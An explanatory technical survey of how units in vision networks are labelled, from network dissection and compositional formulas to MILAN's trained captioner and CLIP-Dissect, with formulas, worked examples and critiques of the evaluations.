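# Describing the units of vision networks in free text: CLIP-based dissection, trained captioners and what followed

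## Labelling a unit from a fixed list of concepts

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a category, such as "kitchen" or "runway". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each slide small filters across the output of the layer below. Engineers choose the layers and the training images, but training sets the filters' weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given filter will respond to. Researchers therefore inspect the filters one at a time and try to name what each one responds to. Since about 2022, several groups have built methods that give this name as free text, which may be a word, a phrase or a sentence. These methods grew out of network dissection, an older method that picks the name from a fixed list of concepts.

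### Units, activation maps and exemplars

A unit is one part of a network that produces a single number at a time. In a convolutional layer it is usually one filter, also known as a channel, and many papers call it a neuron. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. By its last convolutional layer, this network has reduced a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 14 by 14 positions. Unit 150 in that layer, for example, has one value at each position, and this grid of 196 values is the unit's activation map for that photograph.

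One map gives little information about a unit, so researchers run a large collection of images, the probing set, through the network and record the unit's map for each. The unit's exemplar set consists of the images or image regions on which it reaches its highest values. Unit 150's exemplars show airplanes. This is a little surprising, because "airplane" was never a training category; the nearest ones were airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Bau and colleagues checked the finding on ImageNet, a separate collection of single-object photographs. A simple threshold on the unit's peak value separated airliners and warplanes from all other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

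### Network dissection

A person can look at the exemplars of unit 150 and name it "airplane", but a network has thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Network Dissection*. They needed images in which the position of every concept was already labelled, so they merged five existing datasets into one, Broden. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

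The procedure for a unit *k* runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image *x* through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, filling in values between the grid points by interpolation, and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this mask *M<sub>k</sub>(x)*.
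4. For each concept *c*, compare the mask with the pixels that Broden marks as that concept, *L<sub>c</sub>(x)*, by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit gets no label.

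The sums run over every image in the dataset except those with no label of the same category as *c*, so a single striking image cannot determine the result. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy example in which the probing set is one image of six pixels and the unit fires on pixels 1 to 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
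|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Concept B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Concept C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

Concept A shares two pixels with the unit, and together they cover five, which gives a score of 0.40. Concept B also shares two pixels with the unit, but together they cover only four, so B is the better match, with a score of 0.50.

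Real scores are much lower. Unit 150, for example, matches "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. This is partly because the activation threshold makes a unit's mask cover roughly 0.5% of the pixels, whatever the unit responds to. A concept that fills 5% of the pixels therefore cannot score above about 0.1, even if every active pixel falls inside it, so a low IoU can go with a sensible label. Still, 0.04 is a lenient cut-off, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that the results are less impressive than the claims made about them. Even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and the best examples shown reach 30%. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism, reporting that moving the IoU cut-off changes how many units count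 as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks the same. This supports comparisons between networks but not the label of any particular unit.

To test the labels, the authors showed crowd workers 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested units from AlexNet, an older scene classifier, choosing those for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The authors attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden, whose colours and textures are enough to describe only a minority of those units.

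They also tested whether random mixtures of units match concepts as often as single units do. When they replaced the 256 units of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them (a rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer), the number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. So concepts do align with individual units, at least in that layer, and it is reasonable to try labelling units one by one.

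### Two extensions that keep the list

In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced the human pixel labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that assigns concepts to the pixels of an image. The probing images then needed no labels, so the team could use ordinary held-out scene photographs. The list grew to 1,825 concepts, most of them object parts, and the threshold moved from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%. The score for unit 150 comes from this version and measures agreement with the segmenter's airplane labels. The segmenter is far from perfect. Its mean IoU is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for object parts and 23.4% for whole objects.

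The same study partly answered another complaint in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, that overlap with a concept does not show what a unit does for the network. Bau and colleagues took the 20 of the layer's 512 units that were most important for "ski resort" and set them to zero. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. The top four of those units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. However, the team picked the units by their effect on accuracy and read the labels afterwards, so the experiment shows that a few units matter a great deal to a class, but only suggests that they matter because of what their labels name.

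The other extension allows labels to be logical formulas. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Broden's annotations but searched for formulas that join its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They labelled one unit "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula's mask is computed pixel by pixel from the masks of its parts, so IoU works as before. There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They started from single concepts, then repeatedly extended the best candidates by one more concept and kept the ten best results.

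The mean IoU on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some rise was inevitable because a search with more options cannot have a worse optimum, so individual cases are better evidence. Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields. Its IoU is 0.17, and the unit responds to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas of 128 units and judged that 69% described some meaningful combination, while 31% covered at least some unrelated things.

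Beam search can miss the best formula. In the six-pixel example, a search that keeps only one candidate at each step starts from B (0.50), moves to "A AND B" (2/3) and finds no improvement from there. The formula "(C AND NOT A) OR B" covers pixels 1 to 4 and scores 3/4, but to reach it the search would have to keep "C AND NOT A", which it discards early because it scores only 1/3. A wider beam makes such misses rarer. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. They found that, where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best.

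### What a fixed list leaves out

All of this depends on pixel labels. To add "propeller" to Broden, somebody has to outline propellers in many images. The segmentation version moves the labelling work to the segmenter's training, which, as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) points out, needs dense labels and limits the segmenter to the concepts it was trained on. The reliance on masks also limits which units can be described. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate textual explanations, describes both network dissection and the compositional method as suited mainly to convolutional units, which have a spatial map to compare with a mask.

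A more serious problem is that a unit's concept may not be on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such a unit will not score well, however clear its meaning is to a person. It may score below 0.04 and get no label, and so look the same as a unit with no clear meaning. Or it may get the nearest label on the list. The method labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered" when people had described it as responding to windows, and another "crosswalk" when annotators had described it as "horizontal lines". Formulas help only when the list contains the concepts they need. Mu and Andreas report a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images show that all three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, but a reader with only the formula would probably think the unit responds to unrelated things.

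Later work depends less on pixel labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, take their masks from segmenters that accept any list of words at the time of use. On a ResNet-18 scene classifier, formulas from these masks reached about the same mean IoU as formulas from human annotations (0.212 against 0.219 for the unit's weakest range of activations, and 0.079 against 0.070 for the strongest). A user can now add a concept by typing it, but the formulas still can't include a concept the user didn't think of, such as vertical rails.

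### Comparing an image with a text, and writing one

The free-text methods of 2022 got around pixel labels with two kinds of model that other researchers had built for other purposes.

One is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both turn their input into a vector of the same length. Training works on batches of *N* matching pairs (32,768 at a time). It raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs, that is, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* wrong ones. Afterwards anyone can take an image *x* with vector *I*, offer a set of texts with vectors *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T<sub>M</sub>*, and compute

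$$p(t_j\mid x)=\frac{\exp(s\cos(I,T_j))}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(s\cos(I,T_m))}$$

where *s* is a scaling factor fixed in training. The probability is relative to the texts on offer, so a poor description can win against worse ones. Wording matters as well. The bare word "crane" could mean the bird or the machine, and putting class names into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at counting objects, at classifying satellite images and at spotting tumours in tissue, and one would expect it to be a poor judge of units that respond to such things. It also gives one vector for the whole image, with no record of where anything is.

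The other kind of model is a captioner, which composes a sentence. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced an influential one. A convolutional network first turns the image into a set of vectors, one for each location. A second network, an LSTM (a network that carries a memory from step to step), then produces the caption one word at a time. At each step it gives every location a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and computes the weighted sum of the location vectors. From this sum, its memory and the previous word, it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts both the weighting and the word choice to make the captions people wrote for the training images more probable. Multiplying the word probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, so the model can rank sentences as well as generate them. Fluent captions can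 still be wrong, and one of the errors that Xu and colleagues print is a man "wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". An ordinary captioner also describes one image, whereas a description of a unit has to state what many image regions have in common.

Anyone who builds a labelling method from these parts must choose probing images, a source of candidate descriptions, a scoring rule and a way to check the result. The probing images determine which exemplars can appear; unit 150 would look quite different in a collection without airplanes. In CLIP-Dissect, the candidate descriptions come from a word list that the user picks independently of the images, while MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), generates them with a captioner. The scoring rule has to replace IoU, because without masks there is no overlap to measure. Mu and Andreas saw an advantage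 in their formulas because each comes with an explicit measure of its quality, which a sentence from a language model lacks. A free-text method needs other evidence to check its labels, such as people's judgments or tests on units whose meaning is already known.

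## Training a captioner on human descriptions of units

An ordinary captioner describes one image at a time, so in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a captioner on descriptions of units that they collected from people. Their method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), labels a new unit in four steps.

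1. Take the 15 images on which the unit reaches its highest values. In each image, mask the region where the unit exceeds its own 99th percentile, the level it passes only 1% of the time. These masked images are the exemplar set, *E*.
2. Pass the exemplar set to the captioner, which can assign a probability *p(d|E)* to any description *d*. Use beam search to find 50 descriptions with a high probability.
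3. With a second model, which handles only text, compute *p(d)*, the probability that a person would write *d* about any unit at all.
4. Re-rank the 50 candidates by a score that rises with *p(d|E)* and falls with *p(d)*. The top candidate becomes the label.

### The human descriptions

Both models need examples of how people describe units. Existing caption collections cover the objects and actions in a scene, but a unit may respond to an edge, a colour or the lower half of a face. Hernandez and colleagues therefore built their own collection, MILANNOTATIONS, from the exemplar sets of seven networks. Four are versions of two classifiers, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-152, each trained once to recognise the objects in ImageNet and once to recognise the scenes in Places365. Two more are versions of BigGAN, which generates images. The seventh, DINO, is a vision transformer, which cuts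 an image into patches and relates them to one another. It was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels.

The counts for the seven networks add up to 20,272 units, although the project page gives 17,000. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, described each unit, giving about 60,000 descriptions. Each worker saw the 15 images with the active regions highlighted and had to summarise everything inside those regions in one sentence. Workers were warned that the regions might show one thing or several. They first had to pass a short test in which they picked the best caption for two units from another network. The task took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents.

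The descriptions average 4.5 words. For one unit, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may fairly describe the same 15 images, but they lead to different predictions, since someone who had read only the third would not expect the unit to fire on a chain.

The vocabulary changes with depth, which fits earlier findings. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words for the first layer to 10% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. Network dissection labelled first-layer units worst, and people typing descriptions are not limited to Broden's colours and textures.

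### From one image to fifteen masked regions

Hernandez and colleagues kept the LSTM and the weighting from Xu and colleagues' captioner, but gave it one vector for each of the 15 images instead of one for each location in an image. The LSTM therefore distributes its weight over images.

To compute these vectors, they used ResNet-101, another ImageNet classifier, and left its weights fixed. Image *x<sub>j</sub>* passes through this network, and the method reads out the activation maps at five depths: after the first convolutional layer and after each of the four main blocks. It resizes the image's mask *m<sub>j</sub>* to the grid at each depth, multiplies every map by the mask and adds up the result. For channel *c* at depth *ℓ*, this gives

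$$v_{j,\ell,c}=\sum_{p} m_j(p)\; g_{\ell,c}(x_j)(p)$$

where *p* runs over the positions of the grid and *g<sub>ℓ,c</sub>* is the channel's activation map. The numbers from all channels at all five depths together form the vector for that image. The early depths contribute colours and edges, and the later ones contribute objects and scenes, so the same captioner can describe a unit that responds to red and one that responds to dog faces.

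The mask removes map positions outside the active region, but each remaining value deep in ResNet-101 still depends on a large part of the image, including pixels outside the mask. This was partly deliberate, since the team wanted the vectors to reflect mostly, though not exclusively, the active region. The label also depends on ResNet-101 and not only on the network under study, so the captioner cannot distinguish two patterns if ResNet-101 does not.

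### Probable descriptions and informative ones

The most probable description is often a bland one. If a unit responds to dogs, "animals" is true of its exemplars and people write it often, so a captioner will give it a high probability. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the probability of a description given the exemplars with its probability for units in general:

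$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)=\log\frac{p(d\mid E)}{p(d)}$$

A PMI of zero means that the description is as likely with the exemplars as without them. Hernandez and colleagues estimated *p(d)* with a two-layer LSTM trained only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS.

Full PMI creates a new problem. It penalises all common words, including ones like "the" that a normal sentence needs, and the resulting descriptions tend not to be fluent. The team took a remedy from earlier work on image captioning and gave the penalty a weight, *λ*, which makes the score a weighted PMI:

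$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

With *λ* = 0 this is plain captioning, and with *λ* = 1 it is full PMI. An invented example shows the effect of values in between. "Animals" has a probability of 0.165 given the exemplars and 0.10 in general, while "dogs" has 0.042 and 0.004. The exemplars make "animals" 1.65 times as likely as usual and "dogs" 10.5 times as likely. With natural logarithms, the scores are as follows.

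| | $p(d\mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 0.2 | *λ* = 0.43 | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.165 | 0.10 | −1.80 | −1.34 | −0.81 | 0.50 |
| "dogs" | 0.042 | 0.004 | −3.17 | −2.07 | −0.80 | 2.35 |

"Animals" scores higher than "dogs" until *λ* reaches about 0.43. MILAN uses 0.2, where the penalty is mild, so it would choose "animals" here. "Dogs" is 25 times rarer than "animals" in general, but at *λ* = 0.2 it would score higher only if the captioner gave it more than about half the probability of "animals", and in the example it has a quarter. At *λ* = 1, anything above one twenty-fifth would be enough.

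The concern about fluency explains why *λ* should be well below 1, but not why it should be 0.2 in particular, and Hernandez and colleagues report no comparison with other values. They also limit the harm from rare phrases by re-ranking only the 50 candidates from the beam search, to which the captioner already assigns fairly high probability. As a result, a good description outside those 50 cannot be chosen at any value of *λ*.

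### What the re-ranking adds

To find out whether PMI helps, one needs a measure of how close a generated description is to a human one. Counting shared words would be too strict, since "canines" and "dogs" have none in common. Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. A language model first turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. For a human description *x* and a generated one *x̂*, with all vectors scaled to length one, the score has three parts:

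$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i\in x}\max_{\hat x_j\in\hat x}x_i^{\top}\hat x_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_{\hat x_j\in\hat x}\max_{x_i\in x}x_i^{\top}\hat x_j,\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, is the average similarity between each human word and the generated word closest to it. Precision, *P*, is the average similarity between each generated word and the human word closest to it, and *F* combines the two. For example, if a person wrote "dog noses" and the model wrote "noses", the similarity might be 0.95 between the two uses of "noses" and 0.60 between "dog" and "noses". Precision would then be 0.95, recall 0.775 and *F* about 0.85.

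Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, and even unrelated sentences can score well. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, therefore proposes a rescaled version. It takes the average score of a million pairs of random sentences as a baseline *b* and replaces each score *F* with (*F* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With a baseline of 0.80, the "noses" example would drop from 0.85 to 0.27. Rescaling leaves the order of methods unchanged, but rescaled scores cannot be compared with raw ones. The MILAN results are almost certainly rescaled, since some labels in the comparison score as low as .01.

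For the main test, the team held out one classifier at a time, trained MILAN on the other six networks and scored its labels for the held-out classifier. They repeated the scoring with plain captioning, which picks the description with the highest *p(d|E)*.

| Held-out network | Plain captioning | With PMI re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .31 | .37 |
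| ResNet-152, ImageNet | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | .30 | .31 |

Re-ranking improved scores on all four networks by .01 to .08, but the paper reports no spread over repeated training runs. Labels from network dissection scored lower than either version, at .21 to .25. All of these scores measure agreement with people who looked at the same 15 images, and do not test whether the unit fires on other images that fit the description.

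### Units from unfamiliar networks

MILAN would be of little use if it worked only on networks whose units people had already described. The held-out tests above are encouraging, but the six training networks always included a close relative of the network being tested. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments in which the training and test units differed in a specific way.

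| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a network's units | The other 10% | .28 to .52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | .28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | .35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO (vision transformer) | .34 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places365 | .30 |
| Networks trained on Places365 | Networks trained on ImageNet | .33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | .34 |
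| BigGAN | Classifiers | .27 |

The scores across networks fall between .27 and .35, about the same as in the held-out tests. The DINO result is perhaps the most useful, because the captioner had learned only from convolutional units and DINO has a different kind of architecture. For the ImageNet version of ResNet-152, a captioner trained on 90% of the network's units scored .35 on the rest, and one trained on the six other networks also scored .35. For the Places365 version, the corresponding scores were .28 and .31. The captioner trained on other networks had more than four times as many training units, which seems to have made up for the units coming from different networks.

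The paper reports that transfer between tasks is asymmetric: captioners trained on classifiers and tested on BigGAN scored higher (.34) than the reverse (.27). But BigGAN's descriptions appear to be easier to match. Captioners trained and tested on the same network averaged about .51 for BigGAN and .37 for the classifiers, so training on the other kind of network lowered scores by about .17 on BigGAN and only .10 on classifiers. People also used a narrower vocabulary for BigGAN. They used 410 different words to describe the 1,024 units in one layer of its Places365 version, compared with 1,389 for a layer of the same size in the Places365 version of ResNet-152.

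Hernandez and colleagues call these experiments a sanity check. They argue that the real test is whether people can use the descriptions, for instance to find units that respond to faces or to remove units that respond to text.

### How closely people agree with one another

The human descriptions of a unit vary a good deal. Hernandez and colleagues compared the three descriptions of each unit and found that average agreement, measured by BERTScore, ranged from .17 for ResNet-152 to .27 for AlexNet, both trained on Places365. MILAN's scores against the human descriptions are higher than the human agreement scores on every network, but this does not necessarily mean that MILAN agrees with people better than they agree with one another.

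That conclusion depends on how the team calculated the scores. The paper names BERTScore as the metric for both comparisons, but does not explain how the team combined the model's scores against the three human descriptions of a unit. If they kept only the score for the description closest to the model's label, the model would score higher than an average over pairs of people, even if its label were no better than a fourth person's description. The two sets of figures are therefore not safe to compare.

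Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, later compared both kinds of agreement on 103 units from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, choosing only units for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. MILAN's labels had an average BERTScore of .847 against the human descriptions, and the human descriptions had .848 against one another. These are apparently raw scores, which is why they look so much higher than the original ones. On this evidence, MILAN's labels are about as close to human descriptions as those descriptions are to one another, at least in wording. This version of MILAN was trained on Places365 networks, so its training did not include the ImageNet units.

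In the same experiment, Bai and colleagues gave every unit the same label, "depictions", which scored .854, higher than MILAN and the two other methods they tested. It also came first overall on two other measures of text similarity. When three people describe a unit in three different ways, a vague word can be closer to all of them than any specific description is. The team concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to be a standard for judging labelling methods.

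This makes every score in the two tables above less reliable, since a captioner could raise its score by giving vaguer descriptions. Vagueness is less likely to explain the gain from PMI, because re-ranking tends to select descriptions that are less common in general. If vagueness were raising the scores, re-ranking should have lowered them, but they rose on all four networks.

### Where the descriptions go wrong

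Hernandez and colleagues illustrate three kinds of failure with units from three networks.

| Unit from | A person wrote | MILAN produced | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects" | "noodle dishes" | Wrong concept |
| BigGAN | "sea life" | "similar color patterns" | Too vague |
| DINO | "the crowd" | "athletes" | Context instead of the marked region |

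In the AlexNet case, the exemplars included brass instruments, which the captioner mistook for noodles. The paper attributes this kind of error to poor generalization from the training data. The unit also had several kinds of exemplar, but MILAN produced a single name. Similarly, MILAN's label for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes omits the cupcakes. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell that something is missing.

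The paper links the vague label to concepts that did not appear in training. "Similar color patterns" may be true of the sea-life images, but it is also true of many other units. In the crowd example, the highlighted regions show spectators, and the rest of the image presumably shows a sporting event. The captioner receives information about the area outside the mask through the deeper layers of ResNet-101. This is one possible cause of the error, although the paper does not test it.

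Randomly chosen examples in the appendix contain smaller mistakes. MILAN labelled a unit "diagonal lines" where a person had written "horizontal lines". BERTScore probably scores this as a close match, because both phrases contain "lines", and "diagonal" and "horizontal" occur in similar sentences. For a DINO unit, MILAN produced "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which is 15 tokens including the commas, the captioner's maximum.

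The most common criticism of MILAN in later work is that its descriptions are vague, and the paper's own statistics are consistent with this. MILAN used about 1,000 different words across 51,585 descriptions from the generalization tests, while people used about 4,600 across roughly 60,000 descriptions. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and 20% of its words were adjectives, compared with 9% for people.

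Bai and colleagues measured the practical effect by labelling the units in the last block of ResNet-50 and using the labels to find units that could detect classes the network had never trained on. For each class, they picked the unit whose label was closest to the class name and checked how well its activation separated that class from the others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten broad classes, units chosen by their MILAN labels scored .59, where .50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Units chosen by labels from Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues' own method, scored .70. Both methods labelled the same units, so better detectors were available than the ones chosen by MILAN labels.

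Crowd workers also gave MILAN middling ratings. Bai and colleagues asked them whether a label accurately described most of a unit's ten top images, and MILAN averaged 3.2 out of 5 on ResNet-50 and 3.1 on ResNet-18, where 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". The comparison was somewhat unfair to MILAN, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The workers saw the images with the highest average activation, while MILAN uses those with the highest peak activation, and the two sets can differ.

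### A change to the captioner's attention

In *MAMI*, the one direct successor to MILAN's captioner, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) kept the training data and changed only how the LSTM weights its inputs. They were concerned about long human descriptions, which run to 47 words for some ResNet-152 units, though the average is five. MILAN computes its weights with additive attention, in which a small learned function takes the LSTM's current state and an image vector and returns a score. MAMI adds the outputs of two other mechanisms to this. Luong attention multiplies the state and the vector through a learned matrix, and self-attention compares the elements of a sequence with one another.

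The team could not obtain the ImageNet part of the data, so they used the three Places365 networks. The original split into training and test units was not public, so they made their own and retrained MILAN's captioner on it for comparison. On the three networks combined, MAMI raised BERTScore from .473 to .481. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated description shares with a human one, rose from 14.6 to 17.7. In one example, a person listed the tops of buildings, part of a pizza and several other things. MILAN labeled the unit "Roofs and roofs", and MAMI labeled it "Pizza and roofs".

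The three mechanisms may not all be necessary. On each network separately, a single mechanism had a higher BERTScore than the sum of all three. Luong attention scored higher on AlexNet (.437 against .415) and BigGAN (.546 against .533), and self-attention scored higher on ResNet-152 (.361 against .350).

The retrained baseline also gives a rough idea of how stable these scores are. MILAN's published score is .47 when trained and tested on the Places365 version of AlexNet. Fauzulhaq and colleagues got .40 from the same design with a different data split, batch size and learning rate. The .07 difference is about nine times MAMI's gain on the combined data, and larger than the gain from PMI re-ranking on three of the four networks in the original tests.

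## Matching a unit's activations to words with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick, from a long list of words, the one that best fits the images a unit responds to. It needs no training and no human-written descriptions, whereas MILAN needed tens of thousands of descriptions before it could label any unit.

### From activation maps to a word

The user supplies the network, a probing set of *N* images and a concept set of *M* words. The images need no labels. For most of their experiments, Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept set. Labelling then has three steps.

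1. Pass every image through CLIP's image encoder and every word through its text encoder, and scale all the vectors to length one. Multiply each image vector *I<sub>i</sub>* by each word vector *T<sub>j</sub>*. The products fill a matrix *P* with one row for each image and one column for each word:

$$P_{i,j}=I_i\cdot T_j$$

2. Pass the same images through the network under study. For each unit *k*, average the activation map over its positions, which leaves one number per image. These *N* numbers form the unit's activation vector, *q<sub>k</sub>*.
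3. Compare *q<sub>k</sub>* with every column of *P*, and give the unit the word whose column is most similar.

The column for "dog" contains CLIP's scores for how closely the word matches each image. A unit that responds to dogs should be most active on the images with the highest scores in this column. The matrix does not depend on the network under study, so the same matrix can be used for any number of networks.

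In Oikarinen and Weng's public code, the text encoder receives bare words, so an ambiguous one such as "crane" stays ambiguous.

Averaging the activation map discards the location of the activity. A unit with a value of 49 at one position of a 7 by 7 map and zero everywhere else gets the same number as a unit with 1 at all 49 positions. But the method works for any unit that gives one number per image, including units in vision transformers. Oikarinen and Weng labelled units near the end of a transformer trained to recognise ImageNet's objects, and the units with the clearest labels tended to respond to places, such as kitchens and highways.

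### Four ways to compare a unit with a word

The third step needs a definition of "most similar", and Oikarinen and Weng tested four. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and the word's column:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k)=\frac{P_{:,m}^{\top}q_k}{\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert\,\lVert q_k\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity uses every image in the probing set, and most of them barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng think these images get too much weight, which would explain why the measure does poorly in their tests.

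Rank reorder compares only the order of the images. It takes the 5% of images that activate the unit most, sorts them by their CLIP product with the word, and hands out the unit's activations again in that order. If *q'<sub>k</sub>* is the reordered vector, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k)=-\lVert q'_k-q_k\rVert_p\qquad\text{with } p=3$$

Suppose a unit's activations on three images are 9, 5 and 1. If CLIP ranks the images in the same order for a word, reordering changes nothing and the score is 0, the maximum. If CLIP swaps the second and third images, the reordered vector is 9, 1, 5. The differences are 0, 4 and 4, and the score is −(64 + 64)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about −5.0. With this formula, a word could get the highest score by ordering the images correctly even if it suited none of them well. Oikarinen and Weng's code reduces this risk by dividing the error by the square root of the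 word's average CLIP product, which favours words that match the images closely.

The third function is weighted PMI, the score that MILAN uses to re-rank its candidates, but here both of its terms come from CLIP. The probability of word *t<sub>m</sub>* for image *x<sub>i</sub>*, written *p(t<sub>m</sub>|x<sub>i</sub>)*, is CLIP's usual softmax over the words on offer, with a scaling factor *a*. If *B<sub>k</sub>* is the unit's exemplar set, the probability that the word describes the whole set is the product over its images. The penalty needs *p(t<sub>m</sub>)*, the probability that the word describes the exemplars of units in general. MILAN trained a language model for this, whereas Oikarinen and Weng average over the set *C* of units in the same layer:

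$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m,q_k)=\sum_{x_i\in B_k}\log p(t_m\mid x_i)-\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\,\prod_{x_i\in B_j}p(t_m\mid x_i)\Big)$$

They used the top 28 images, *a* = 2 and *λ* = 0.6. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every word, so the first term ranks words by their average CLIP product over the 28 images. The second term makes a unit's label depend on the other units in its layer. For example, 118 of the 1,000 units in the output layer of an ImageNet classifier represent dog breeds, so "dog" suits many units and receives a large penalty.

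### SoftWPMI

Weighted PMI requires a fixed number of exemplars. Twenty-eight may be too many for a unit with only ten good matches in the probing set and too few for a unit with hundreds. The fourth function, SoftWPMI, instead gives each image a probability of belonging to the exemplar set.

Let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if image *x<sub>i</sub>* belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. The product over the exemplar set then becomes a product over all the probing images, since anything raised to the power 0 is 1:

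$$p(t_m\mid B_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(t_m\mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

Now let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that image *x<sub>i</sub>* belongs. Its factor is *p(t<sub>m</sub>|x<sub>i</sub>)* with probability *m<sub>i</sub>* and 1 otherwise, so the expected value of the factor is

$$m_i\,p(t_m\mid x_i)+(1-m_i)=1+m_i\big(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\big)$$

If the memberships of different images are statistically independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values:

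$$\mathbb{E}[p(t_m\mid B_k)]=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1+m_i\big(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\big)\Big]$$

SoftWPMI replaces *p(t<sub>m</sub>|B<sub>k</sub>)* with this expression in both terms of weighted PMI. It reduces to the original score when every membership is 0 or 1.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If a unit responds to dogs, two similar photographs of dogs will usually be either both in its exemplar set or both outside it. Suppose each photograph has a 0.5 probability of being in the set, and the word has a probability of 0.5 for each photograph. Under independence, the expected product is 0.75², or about 0.56. If the two photographs are always in or out together, it is the average of 0.25 and 1, or about 0.63. Oikarinen and Weng do not test the assumption, so the evidence for SoftWPMI is the labels it produces.

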